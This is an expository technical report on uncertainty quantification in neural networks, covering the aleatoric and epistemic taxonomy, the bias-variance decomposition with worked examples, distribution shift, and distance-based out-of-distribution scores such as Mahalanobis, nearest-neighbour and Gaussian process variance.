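# Distance-based uncertainty in neural networks: separating distribution shift, limited data and model bias

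## What are the sources of uncertainty in a neural network's prediction?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function's outputs match a collection of labelled examples. The trained network then gives an output for any input of the right format, even one that looks nothing like the examples. Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that tries to estimate how wrong each prediction might be. One family of methods measures how far an input lies from the training data and treats a large distance as a reason for doubt. But a prediction can go wrong for several unrelated reasons that call for different remedies, and a single distance may not be enough to distinguish them.

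### Chance and ignorance

Most of the literature starts from two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, is randomness in the label once the input is fixed. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the true relation between input and label. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two together, illustrates the difference with a person who knows the exact probability of every label at a given input. That person would have no epistemic uncertainty there, and any doubt they still had about the next label would be aleatoric.

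Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained networks on records of New York taxi trips to predict a trip's duration from 14 input variables. Two trips with the same values for all 14 can still take different times because of traffic or the driver's route. This uncertainty is aleatoric, because more records with the same 14 variables would not remove it. If the records contain hardly any trips from an outlying district at four in the morning, predictions for such trips may be poor because of epistemic uncertainty, which more records of those trips would remove.

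How much of the uncertainty is aleatoric depends on which inputs the model receives, though. Adding a fifteenth variable to record the route would explain some of the scatter. *JUCAL* therefore treats aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible only for a given set of measurements.

### Five sources of epistemic uncertainty

In *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023) divided epistemic uncertainty into three parts: error from the choice of model, variation from the choice of training data, and variation from the training run. Jiménez and colleagues merged this scheme with others and arrived at five sources in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

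*Approximation error* arises when no function the model can represent matches the true relation. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved relation will be wrong somewhere, no matter how much data there is. This error is usually small for large neural networks. Universal approximation theorems guarantee that a sufficiently wide network can come close to any continuous function, and both papers treat the error as negligible or vanishing in that setting.

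*Estimation bias* can remain even when the class contains the truth. Practitioners use regularisation to keep a network from fitting chance patterns in a small sample. They penalise large weights, stop training early or switch off random units during training (dropout). These methods tend to smooth the learned function in every run, so averaging many runs does not cancel the resulting error. Jiménez and colleagues think this source deserves much more attention than it gets, because approximation error is so small in modern networks. Approximation error and estimation bias together make up the *model bias*, which is the gap between the truth and the average prediction over training sets and training runs.

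*Data uncertainty* arises because the training set is only one of many possible samples, and a different sample of the same size would have produced a different network. Huang and colleagues call it data variability and describe it as the most standard epistemic uncertainty in classical statistics.

*Procedural uncertainty* comes from randomness in training. The weights start at random values and the examples arrive in random order, so two runs on the same data can produce different functions. Jiménez and colleagues describe this uncertainty as present even with infinite data, though in their simulation it shrank as the training set grew from 50 to 500 examples, because the starting point matters less when the data constrain the network more.

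*Distributional uncertainty* arises when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. This category in the taxonomy comes from *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018), which criticizes earlier methods for either confusing it with noise or treating it as part of the uncertainty about the weights.

### Four networks at one input

For squared error, noise and the first four of these sources fit into a single equation. Suppose that the label at input $x$ is $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $f(x)$ is the true mean and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2(x)$. Write $\hat f_{D,\gamma}(x)$ for the prediction of a network trained on dataset $D$ with random choices $\gamma$, and $\bar f(x)$ for the average of that prediction over all datasets of the same size and all random choices. Then

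$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f_{D,\gamma}(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\sigma^2(x)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\big(f(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{D,\gamma}\big(\hat f_{D,\gamma}(x)\big)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

To derive this, we write the error as $\varepsilon + (f-\bar f) + (\bar f-\hat f)$ and square it. The cross terms average to zero because the noise in a new label is independent of training and the deviations of predictions from their own average have mean zero.

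The law of total variance then divides the last term into a procedural and a data part:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{D,\gamma}(\hat f) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(\hat f \mid D)\big]}_{\text{procedural}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\hat f \mid D]\big)}_{\text{data}}.$$

The procedural part is how much predictions vary between training runs on the same dataset, averaged over datasets. The data part is how much predictions vary between datasets after averaging over the training runs on each one.

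A small case shows the arithmetic. Let the true mean at some input be 1.0 and the noise variance 0.04. There are two possible datasets and two possible seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices), hence four networks:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Dataset B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The overall mean prediction is 0.65, which is 0.35 below the true value of 1.0, so the squared bias is 0.1225. Within each dataset, the two predictions lie 0.1 either side of their mean, so the procedural variance is 0.01. The dataset means lie 0.05 either side of 0.65, so the data variance is 0.0025. Adding the squared bias and the two variances to the noise of 0.04 gives 0.175. Calculating the error directly gives the same total, because the four squared distances from 1.0 (0.16, 0.04, 0.25 and 0.09) average 0.135, and adding the noise makes 0.175.

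That 0.135 is the average *excess risk* of the four networks, which is their expected loss above the lowest that any predictor could reach at this input. Bias accounts for about nine tenths of it, but one could not detect the bias from the table, because all four predictions fall on the same side of the truth and lie fairly close together. An engineer with only dataset A would see 0.6 and 0.8 and could work out only the variation between seeds.

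The bias can be divided further if one knows what the best network in the class would predict. If it would predict 0.9, approximation error contributes its squared distance from the truth, 0.01, and the remaining 0.1125 is estimation bias. Jiménez and colleagues define the two as differences in expected loss, averaged over all inputs, so they always add up to the total. Under this definition, estimation bias can be negative, because the average of many models need not belong to the class. For example, averaging decision stumps, which are rules with a single yes-or-no split, can produce a more complex tree, which might predict better than the best single stump.

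The split between procedural and data variance can depend on whether the dataset or the seed is fixed first. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (Neal et al., 2018) applies the law of total variance in the order given above and calls the parts variance due to optimization and variance due to sampling, but fixing the seed first is equally valid. In the table, both orders give the same split because moving from seed 1 to seed 2 adds 0.2 on either dataset. If the entries for dataset B are swapped, so that seed 1 gives 0.7 and seed 2 gives 0.5, the total variance is still 0.0125 and the original order still assigns 0.01 of it to procedure. In the reverse order, both seeds average 0.65, so the procedural part is zero and all the variance is assigned to data.

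The disputed 0.01 comes from the interaction between dataset and seed. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, showed that the choice of order had led to contradictory explanations of double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as networks grow. They recommended giving the interaction its own term. Jiménez and colleagues keep the two-part formula, so their procedural figure includes the interaction.

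Expected loss also equals noise plus bias plus variance for any proper scoring rule, not only squared error. A proper scoring rule is a loss for probabilistic predictions that is lowest, in expectation, when the prediction equals the true distribution. The logarithmic loss used to train most classifiers is one example. In the general decomposition, an entropy replaces the noise variance, and a divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another, replaces the squared differences. The central prediction becomes the distribution with the smallest average divergence to the trained networks' outputs, which is not always their plain average.

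### When the test data differ from the training data

The equation omits distributional uncertainty, and adding another term would not be the right way to include it. The joint distribution of inputs and labels is $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, and either factor can change between training and use. In *covariate shift*, the frequencies of the inputs, $p(x)$, change, but the relation between input and label, $p(y\mid x)$, stays the same. In *concept shift*, $p(y\mid x)$ changes.

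Jiménez and colleagues trained on taxi trips from before June 2016 and tested on later ones. More trips to the airport in summer would be covariate shift, while roadworks on a bridge that made the same trips slower would be concept shift. Malinin and Gales use the term "dataset shift", which covers both. Jiménez and colleagues write distributional uncertainty as a change in $p(y\mid x)$, which taken literally is only concept shift, although they also credit distance-based methods, which look at inputs, with capturing a form of it.

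Covariate shift leaves every term of the error equation unchanged at each input, but the average error rises when the new inputs fall where bias and variance are large, as often happens where training examples are scarce. Concept shift changes the true mean. If the mean goes from 1.0 to 1.4 in the example and the noise stays the same, the squared bias rises from 0.1225 to 0.5625 and the expected squared error from 0.175 to 0.615. The four predictions and the input's position relative to the training data stay the same, so no score computed from the input alone can detect the change, whatever notion of distance it uses.

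### Splitting a model's own uncertainty

The true mean is unknown outside a simulation, and collecting the training set again is rarely practical. Practical methods therefore substitute a *second-order distribution*, which is a distribution over predictive distributions. An ordinary classifier outputs one set of class probabilities, whereas a second-order method outputs many sets or a formula describing how they vary. The variation may come from a deep ensemble, which is several networks trained on the same data from different random starts, or from a Bayesian network, which treats the weights themselves as uncertain. We write $\theta$ for a draw from this distribution. There are two standard ways to split the total uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic estimate.

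The split for regression uses variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric estimate}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,\theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic estimate}}.$$

If the two networks trained on dataset A each also output the correct noise variance of 0.04, the aleatoric estimate is 0.04, the epistemic estimate is 0.01 and the total is 0.05. Their average squared error is 0.14. The missing 0.09 is the squared distance between their mean, 0.7, and the truth. The formula resembles the error decomposition above, but it describes the spread of a model's outputs and has no term containing the truth. In practice the noise estimate is also unreliable, because a network that learns its own noise level tends to count some of its bias as noise.

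For classification the usual split uses entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

$$\underbrace{H\big[\mathbb{E}_\theta\, p(y\mid x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\, H\big[p(y\mid x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric estimate}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta\mid x)}_{\text{epistemic estimate}}.$$

The last term is the mutual information between label and model, which is how much learning the right $\theta$ would reduce uncertainty about the label, on average. For example, if two networks both give each of two classes probability 0.5, the total entropy is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one network instead gives the first class probability 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, their average is still 0.5 and the total is still one bit, but the expected entropy is only about 0.47 bits and the remaining 0.53 bits are mutual information. The averaged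 prediction alone can't distinguish these two cases.

Whether variance or entropy is the right measure of uncertainty depends on what the prediction is for. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) defines uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects after choosing the best action under current beliefs. With squared error, the best action is to predict the mean, and the expected loss is the variance. With logarithmic loss, the best action is to report one's full beliefs, and the expected loss is their entropy.

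### Where the definitions clash

Some of the confusion in this literature is purely terminological. Malinin and Gales use "data uncertainty" for label noise and overlapping classes, which they describe as a "known-unknown". Jiménez and colleagues use the same phrase for variation between training sets, as this report does from here on. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) still uses the older meaning. "Model uncertainty" is even more ambiguous, since it can mean all epistemic uncertainty, model bias or, in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021), approximation error alone.

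| Phrase | Where | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Data uncertainty | Malinin and Gales; *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* | Label noise (aleatoric) |
| Data uncertainty | Jiménez and colleagues | Variation between training sets |
| Model uncertainty | Malinin and Gales; *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* | Epistemic uncertainty generally |
| Model uncertainty | Jiménez and colleagues | Approximation error plus estimation bias |
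| Model uncertainty | *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* | Approximation error |

One of the deeper disagreements concerns bias. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position* (a different position paper from that of Jiménez and colleagues), consider a straight line fitted to data from a quadratic curve. Even infinite data would not remove the remaining error. Some researchers conclude that the error is irreducible and therefore aleatoric, while others call it epistemic because a more flexible model would remove it. The label matters in practice because a team that treats the error as noise may stop looking for a better model. It also changes the epistemic estimate in the many frameworks that define epistemic uncertainty as total uncertainty minus the aleatoric part. Jiménez and colleagues classify the error as epistemic, which seems the better choice for telling sources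 apart, if only because noise and bias have different remedies.

A more radical view is that no uncertainty is inherently aleatoric or epistemic. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that somebody who knew a coin's full physical state could predict a toss better than chance, so the uncertainty in this textbook example of chance would then count as epistemic. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, as retold in ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, concluded that the labels only communicate which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) likewise calls the split of predictive entropy "a modeling convention".

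Bickford Smith and colleagues attribute the confusion to researchers using two words, "aleatoric" and "epistemic", for many different quantities. Researchers have used "aleatoric" to mean the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the evaluation data, the entropy that would remain in a model's prediction after infinite data, and the expected entropy computed from the current model. These quantities can all differ. The expected entropy from the current model is at best an estimate of the entropy that would remain after infinite data, and with little data the estimate can be a poor one.

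*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample to the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. It has two inputs, 0 and 1. Every training example is at input 0, where labels are fair coin flips. At input 1, the label equals a hidden bit set by a separate fair flip, so the training labels carry no information about it. The mutual information between the hidden bit and the label at input 1 is one bit, so the standard measure classes all the uncertainty there as epistemic. A million more training examples at input 0 would leave it at one bit, although a single example at input 1 would reduce it to zero.

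Young argues that the definition's practical uses, such as choosing inputs for further sampling, assume more data of the same kind as before. This is his answer to the possible defence that "more data" means any data at all. He holds that one must say how the new data would be collected before calling any uncertainty reducible, and Bickford Smith and colleagues build the same condition into their own definition. The problem remains even if the training data occasionally include input 1. In a version of the example with some label noise at that input, the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the share of examples at input 1.

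A distance score is designed to flag this kind of unsampled input. But the score would be just as high if the label at input 1 were a coin flip with known odds, leaving nothing to learn.

Kirchhof and colleagues also show that researchers disagree about what counts as high epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a learner has narrowed the probability of a positive label at some input to two equally likely candidates, exactly 0 and exactly 1. Measured by mutual information, this belief has the maximum uncertainty, one bit, because the candidates predict opposite labels. A belief spread evenly over all probabilities between 0 and 1 scores only about 0.28 bits. Under a rival set of axioms, uncertainty shrinks as the set of plausible models shrinks, so the even spread is the most uncertain state and the two-candidate belief is close to the least uncertain.

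Distance scores belong to a third school, which ties epistemic uncertainty to how well the training data cover the input. On this view, the learner's epistemic uncertainty depends on how many training examples lay near the input compared with elsewhere, and on an assumption about how fast uncertainty should grow with distance from them. Knowing the learner's two candidates is therefore not enough to determine it.

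## How is distance to the training data turned into an uncertainty score?

Distance between raw inputs is rarely a good measure of how similar they are. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels, for example, changes almost every pixel value but hardly changes what the photograph shows. Most methods therefore measure distance in feature space, usually in the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. A typical image classifier represents each image there as a vector of perhaps 512 numbers, and images of the same class tend to be close together. The scores below work only if unfamiliar inputs end up far from the training data, which feature collapse can prevent.

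A network's class probabilities cannot replace a measure of distance from the training data. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, point out that an ordinary output layer's confidence depends instead on how far an input lies from the boundaries between classes. Suppose a classifier with one input variable is trained on inputs between −1 and 1 and assigns the positive class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2x})$. Its confidence rises from 88% at $x=1$ to 99.995% at $x=5$, far outside the training data.

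### Mahalanobis distance to the class means

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class mean, relative to how much the training features vary in that direction. Once the network is trained, one passes all $N$ training examples through it and records their feature vectors $z_i$. Averaging the vectors of each class $c$ gives a class mean $\mu_c$. The deviations from these means, pooled over all classes, give a single covariance matrix:

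$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top .$$

After this step the training examples are no longer needed. For a new input with feature vector $z$, the score is

$$M(z) = \min_c\, (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c).$$

This is a squared distance, although the literature usually omits the word "squared". Taking the square root would not change how the inputs rank.

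If two uncorrelated features have variances 1 and 0.04, a step of length 1 from a class mean has a Mahalanobis score of $1^2/1 = 1$ along the first axis and $1^2/0.04 = 25$ along the second. The Euclidean distance is the same for both steps. The Mahalanobis score is higher along the second axis because that feature has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so a step of 1 is five standard deviations.

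Lee and colleagues justified the score with a probability model. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes share the covariance $\Sigma$, the log density of class $c$ at $z$ is $-\tfrac12 (z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$ plus a constant. Expanding the product gives a term $-\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$, which is the same for every class and cancels when we convert the densities into class probabilities. The rest is linear in $z$, as in a standard classifier's output layer. The cancelled term grows in magnitude as $z$ moves away from the data in any direction, so the distance score retains information that the class probabilities lack.

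Gaussian features with a shared covariance lead to a standard output layer, but the converse does not hold. Lee and colleagues claim only that the features "might" follow such a distribution.

*Igeood* (2022), which proposes a rival detector, notes that $\Sigma$ is often not of full rank, meaning that the training features do not vary at all in some directions. The matrix then has no inverse, and the usual replacement, the pseudo-inverse, gives those directions zero weight, so departures along them do not affect the score. In the example, shrinking the second variance from 0.04 towards zero would push the score of 25 towards infinity, but at exactly zero the pseudo-inverse would make it 0.

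In the published method, Lee and colleagues also made two additions to the basic score. They nudged each test input slightly in the direction that lowered its distance, and they combined scores from several layers using weights learned on validation data. They tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the basic score detected 54.5% of the unfamiliar ones, and the score with both additions detected 96.4%. Later work mostly uses the basic score on the penultimate layer alone.

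### Subtracting what all classes share

The Mahalanobis score is a sum over feature directions, $\sum_d l_d^2/\lambda_d$, where $l_d$ is how far the input lies from the class mean in direction $d$ and $\lambda_d$ is the variance in that direction (an eigenvalue of $\Sigma$). Each term averages exactly 1 over the training set, so with 512 features, training examples have an average score of 512 when measured from their own class means. If the features are Gaussian, the standard deviation of the score is $\sqrt{2\times 512}=32$. An input that lies three standard deviations out in one important direction adds only 9 to the score, which is hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation in the other 511 terms.

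Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) observed this problem in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. They tested a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, using CIFAR-10 images as the unfamiliar inputs. The CIFAR-10 images had clearly larger distances than the CIFAR-100 images in the 120 directions with the most variance. The two sets had similar distances in the remaining directions, which still made up a large part of the total.

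Their remedy, the *relative Mahalanobis distance*, fits one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the class labels. If $M_0(z)$ is the distance to this background Gaussian and $M_c(z)$ the distance to class $c$, the score is

$$R(z) = \min_c\,\big[M_c(z) - M_0(z)\big].$$

Up to a constant and a factor of two, this score is a log-likelihood ratio between the background model and the best-fitting class model. Directions in which the data vary in the same way within each class and across the whole dataset contribute almost equally to both distances, so their contributions nearly cancel.

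Suppose two equally common classes have means $(-3,0)$ and $(3,0)$ and the within-class variances of 1 and 0.04 used above. Across the whole dataset, the variance of the first feature is $1+9=10$, and the variance of the second is still 0.04.

| Feature vector | Distance to nearest class | Distance to background | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), a class mean | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| (3, 1), unusual in the second feature | 25 | 25.9 | −0.9 |
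| (0, 0), between the classes | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Of the three points, the plain score ranks $(3,1)$ as the strangest, while the relative score ranks $(0,0)$ as the strangest and gives $(3,1)$ the same score as a class mean. Treating $(3,1)$ like a class mean helps if the second feature records something irrelevant, such as brightness, but hurts if that feature is what makes the input unfamiliar.

In the CIFAR test, the change raised the AUROC from 75% to 81%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. The advantage mostly disappeared, except on a genomics dataset, when Ren and colleagues further trained large pre-trained networks on the task. They suspect that this extra training removes the features that had been obscuring the useful ones.

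### Neighbours and densities

A class mean can lie where there are no training examples. Suppose half of a class has the feature value −1 and the other half +1. The class mean is 0 and the variance is 1, so the Mahalanobis score is 0 at the mean, where there are no examples, and 1 at every training example.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) measures distance to individual training examples instead of class means. The paper also reports a statistical test that rejected normality for the features of each class, which is evidence against the Gaussian model. The method stores the feature vector of every training example, scaled to length 1. It scales a new input's vector in the same way and calculates its Euclidean distance to every stored vector. The score, $r_k(z)$, is the distance to the $k$-th nearest. Sun, Ming and colleagues used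 validation data to choose $k$ from ten candidates, settling on $k=50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k=200$ for CIFAR-100. A related method for labelling each part of an image, *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022), averages the distances to the $k$ nearest vectors instead.

Neighbour distance is closely related to density. A ball around $z$ that reaches the $k$-th neighbour contains $k$ of the $n$ training vectors, which gives the estimate

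$$\hat p(z) = \frac{k}{n\,V_m\,r_k(z)^m},$$

where $m$ is the number of dimensions and $V_m$ the volume of a ball of radius 1. A larger $r_k$ always means a lower estimated density, so both quantities rank inputs identically.

A kernel density estimate instead places a small bump on each training vector and averages their heights at $z$:

$$\hat p(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_h(z-z_i).$$

Lee and colleagues mention earlier detectors that used such estimates on network features. The result depends heavily on the width $h$ of the bumps. With Gaussian bumps of width 0.5 and peak height 1 centred on training points at −1 and +1, the average height is 0.14 at 0 and 0.50 at 1, so the empty middle correctly looks unfamiliar. With width 1, the heights are 0.61 and 0.57, so the middle looks more familiar than the data.

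An option that needs less computation is to fit a Gaussian with its own covariance to each class and add up the densities, weighted by class frequency. This can rank inputs differently from Mahalanobis distance because a Gaussian's density also depends on its spread. In one dimension, a class with standard deviation 0.2 has a peak five times as high as an equally common class with standard deviation 1, although an input at either mean has distance zero.

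These methods differ greatly in what they must store. The table gives the amounts for 50,000 training images, ten classes and 512 features.

| Score | Stored after training | Computed for a new input |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 10 means and one 512 × 512 matrix, about 270,000 numbers | Distance to each mean |
| Relative Mahalanobis | One more mean and matrix, about 530,000 numbers in all | The same, minus the background distance |
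| $k$-th neighbour | All feature vectors, 25.6 million numbers | Distances to the stored vectors, then a sort |
| Kernel density | All feature vectors and the width | Average height of the bumps |

The neighbour search is less of a burden than it appears from the table. Sun and colleagues point to approximate search software that takes milliseconds even with billions of stored images.

### Corrections from 2025

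The Mahalanobis score worked very well with some networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and badly with others that classified just as accurately. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traced much of the difference to the length of the feature vectors. If the features of a class followed a high-dimensional Gaussian, their lengths would all be close to one value. In the networks where the score did badly, the lengths varied far more, both within and between classes.

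As a result, the score partly measured vector length, so longer vectors received higher scores whether or not the input was familiar. This explained why detectors had missed seemingly easy cases such as plain black images, which contain little variation and tend to produce small activations, and therefore short vectors.

The correction is to divide every feature vector by its length before estimating the means and the covariance, and to do the same for each new input. Müller and Hein tested it on 44 ImageNet networks and five sets of unfamiliar images. They measured the false-positive rate, the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when it is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The correction lowered the average rate from 42.5% to 34.9% and improved 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions had been trained with a recipe that already produced vectors of similar length,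 so there was little to correct.

Scaling also discards the length of each feature vector, so the score cannot detect an input that is unusual only in that length. Some earlier researchers had treated short feature vectors as a warning sign, but Müller and Hein argue that this pattern does not hold in general.

Sun and colleagues found that neighbour distance worked better than the ordinary Mahalanobis score, which uses class means. But their neighbour method scaled the vectors to length 1, and the ordinary Mahalanobis score does not. When Müller and Hein scaled the vectors for the Mahalanobis score too, it did better than neighbour distance on all 44 ImageNet networks, so part of the neighbour method's earlier advantage may have come from the scaling. Scaling is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the neighbour method also beat a Mahalanobis method designed for scaled features.

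*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix dynamically, whereas the standard method uses one fixed estimate from the training data. On unfamiliar images that resemble the training classes, this raised the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis score from about 69% to 80%. It also improved the relative score.

### What does "distance-aware" mean?

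Liu and colleagues formally defined the idea behind these scores and motivated the definition with a worst-case argument. Suppose an opponent can choose the labels freely wherever there are no training data. We score predictions with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. With two classes, a prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 1.62 if the opponent picks the second class. A prediction of 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.5 whichever class the opponent picks. The safest policy is therefore to trust the model inside the training domain and give all classes equal probability outside it.

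That policy requires an estimate of whether an input belongs to the domain, and Liu and colleagues conclude that a model needs a good notion of distance from the training data. They call a model *input distance aware* if some summary of its predictive uncertainty, $u(x)$, such as entropy or variance, satisfies

$$u(x) = v\big(d(x)\big), \qquad d(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\|x-x'\|^2,$$

where $v$ is a monotonic function and $x'$ is drawn from the training domain. The distance should reflect meaningful differences between inputs, such as differences in the meaning of two sentences. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, kept the definition but replaced the average squared distance with the average distance.

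Neither average matches the intuition. We can see this by comparing the empty point 0 with the point 1 when half of the training inputs are at −1 and half at +1.

| Measure of distance | At 0 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared distance (2020 definition) | 1 | 2 |
| Average distance (2022 definition) | 1 | 1 |
| Distance to the nearest training input | 1 | 0 |

Under the 2022 definition, a distance-aware model must be equally uncertain at both points. The 2020 definition is worse because, if uncertainty rises with distance, the model must be most certain at the mean of the data, even if there are no data there. This is because the average squared distance to the data equals the squared distance to their mean plus a constant. Using the distance to the nearest training input gives the intended result in this case, but a single stray training input at 0 would reduce that distance to zero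 there, which is one reason to use the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour instead.

The worst-case argument doesn't justify the averages, because it shows only that a model needs to estimate whether an input belongs to the training domain. It is also deliberately pessimistic. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 paper that equal probabilities for all classes may be too cautious when an unfamiliar input resembles a known class, as a pickup truck resembles a truck.

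### Gaussian process variance

The model that Liu and colleagues offer as the classic case of distance awareness is the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. It uses a kernel, which specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. With signal variance 1, a common choice is

$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\Big),$$

where the length scale $\ell$ controls how quickly the correlation fades with distance. After training on inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with noise variance $\sigma_n^2$, the variance of the function at a new input $x$ is

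$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\big) = 1 - k_x^\top\,(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\,k_x .$$

Here $k_x$ contains the kernel values between $x$ and each training input, and $K$ contains those between all pairs of training inputs. The variance is 1 before any data, and each training input reduces it most near that input.

For one training input at 0, with $\ell=1$ and $\sigma_n^2=0.01$, the formula becomes $1-e^{-x^2}/1.01$. This gives about 0.01 at the training input, 0.23 at $x=0.5$ and 0.98 at $x=2$. The variance approaches 1 as $x$ moves away from the training input, as intended.

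But the Gaussian process doesn't satisfy either version of that definition. With one training input at −1, another at +1 and the same settings, the variance is about 0.36 at 0 and 0.01 at 1. The average distance is the same at both points, so the variance can't be a function of it. The average squared distance rises from 1 to 2 while the variance falls, but farther out both rise, so the variance isn't a monotonic function of that either. The variances are sensible here, which suggests that the problem is with the definition.

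The variance formula contains no labels. The predicted mean at 0.5 is about 4.4 if the label at 0 is 5 and about −4.4 if the label is −5, but the variance is 0.23 in both cases. Labels can still affect the variance indirectly, because practitioners often use them to choose the length scale and noise variance, and a network learns its features from them. For classification, the approximation in SNGP, the method Liu and colleagues built on this model, also weights each training example by a factor that depends on the predicted probabilities. None of this compares predictions with the truth at the new input, so the variance may not reflect a systematic error.

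Unlike the distance to the nearest example, the variance also depends on how many examples there are and how noisy they are. With a noise variance of 1, a single example at 0 gives a variance of 0.5 at that point, and 100 examples at 0 reduce it to about 0.01. With a noise variance of 0.01, a single example at 0 gives a variance of 0.5 at a distance of about 0.83. A variance of 0.5 can therefore come from one noisy measurement at the input or one precise measurement farther away.

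SNGP approximates the calculation because the exact version requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every training example. For 50,000 examples, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries, and the time needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of examples.

### From a distance to an expected error

Raw distances rank inputs, which is enough for OOD detection because a detector only has to separate high scores from low ones. The ratio between two scores is not a ratio of uncertainty or of error probability. For example, taking the square root of Mahalanobis scores of 25 and 1 gives 5 and 1, which changes the ratio but not the order. Neighbour distances between vectors of length 1 always lie between 0 and 2, but that range is unrelated to the size of an error.

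A detector's threshold can be tied to a probability. Sun and colleagues choose it so that a large share of familiar inputs, typically 95%, passes. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) calculates each reference example's distance to its own $k$-th neighbour, sorts these distances and uses a quantile as the cut-off. With 50,000 examples and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%, the cut-off is the 47,500th smallest distance. If the reference examples are the training data, the true false-alarm rate may exceed 5%, because the network was fitted to those examples and new inputs of the same kind may lie somewhat farther out. The 5% is the rate at which the detector rejects familiar inputs and does not estimate how wrong the network will be on inputs beyond the cut-off.

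Turning distance into an amount of uncertainty requires a further assumption or more data. Detommaso, Gasparin and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors*, make this explicit. In a Bayesian network, the prior is the distribution of the weights before training. They let its standard deviation grow with the distance $d_0(x)$ to the nearest training features:

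$$\sigma(x) = \sigma_0 + e^{\phi}\,d_0(x).$$

The parameter $\phi$ sets the rate at which uncertainty increases with distance. If $\sigma_0=1$ and $d_0=2$, a rate of 1 gives a standard deviation of 3, while a rate of 0.1 gives 1.2. The distance is the same in both cases, so it can't determine which rate is right. Detommaso and colleagues choose $\phi$ in a separate calibration step that aims for a desired level of uncertainty away from the data.

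The scale of the Gaussian process variance depends on the chosen settings, even though the variance is in the squared units of the label. If the signal variance were 100 instead of 1, the variance far from the data would approach 100. Doubling the length scale in the one-example case lowers the variance at $x=2$ from 0.98 to 0.64. Practitioners can estimate these settings from the training data, but the estimates describe how the function behaves where there are data, and using them elsewhere assumes that the function behaves the same way there.

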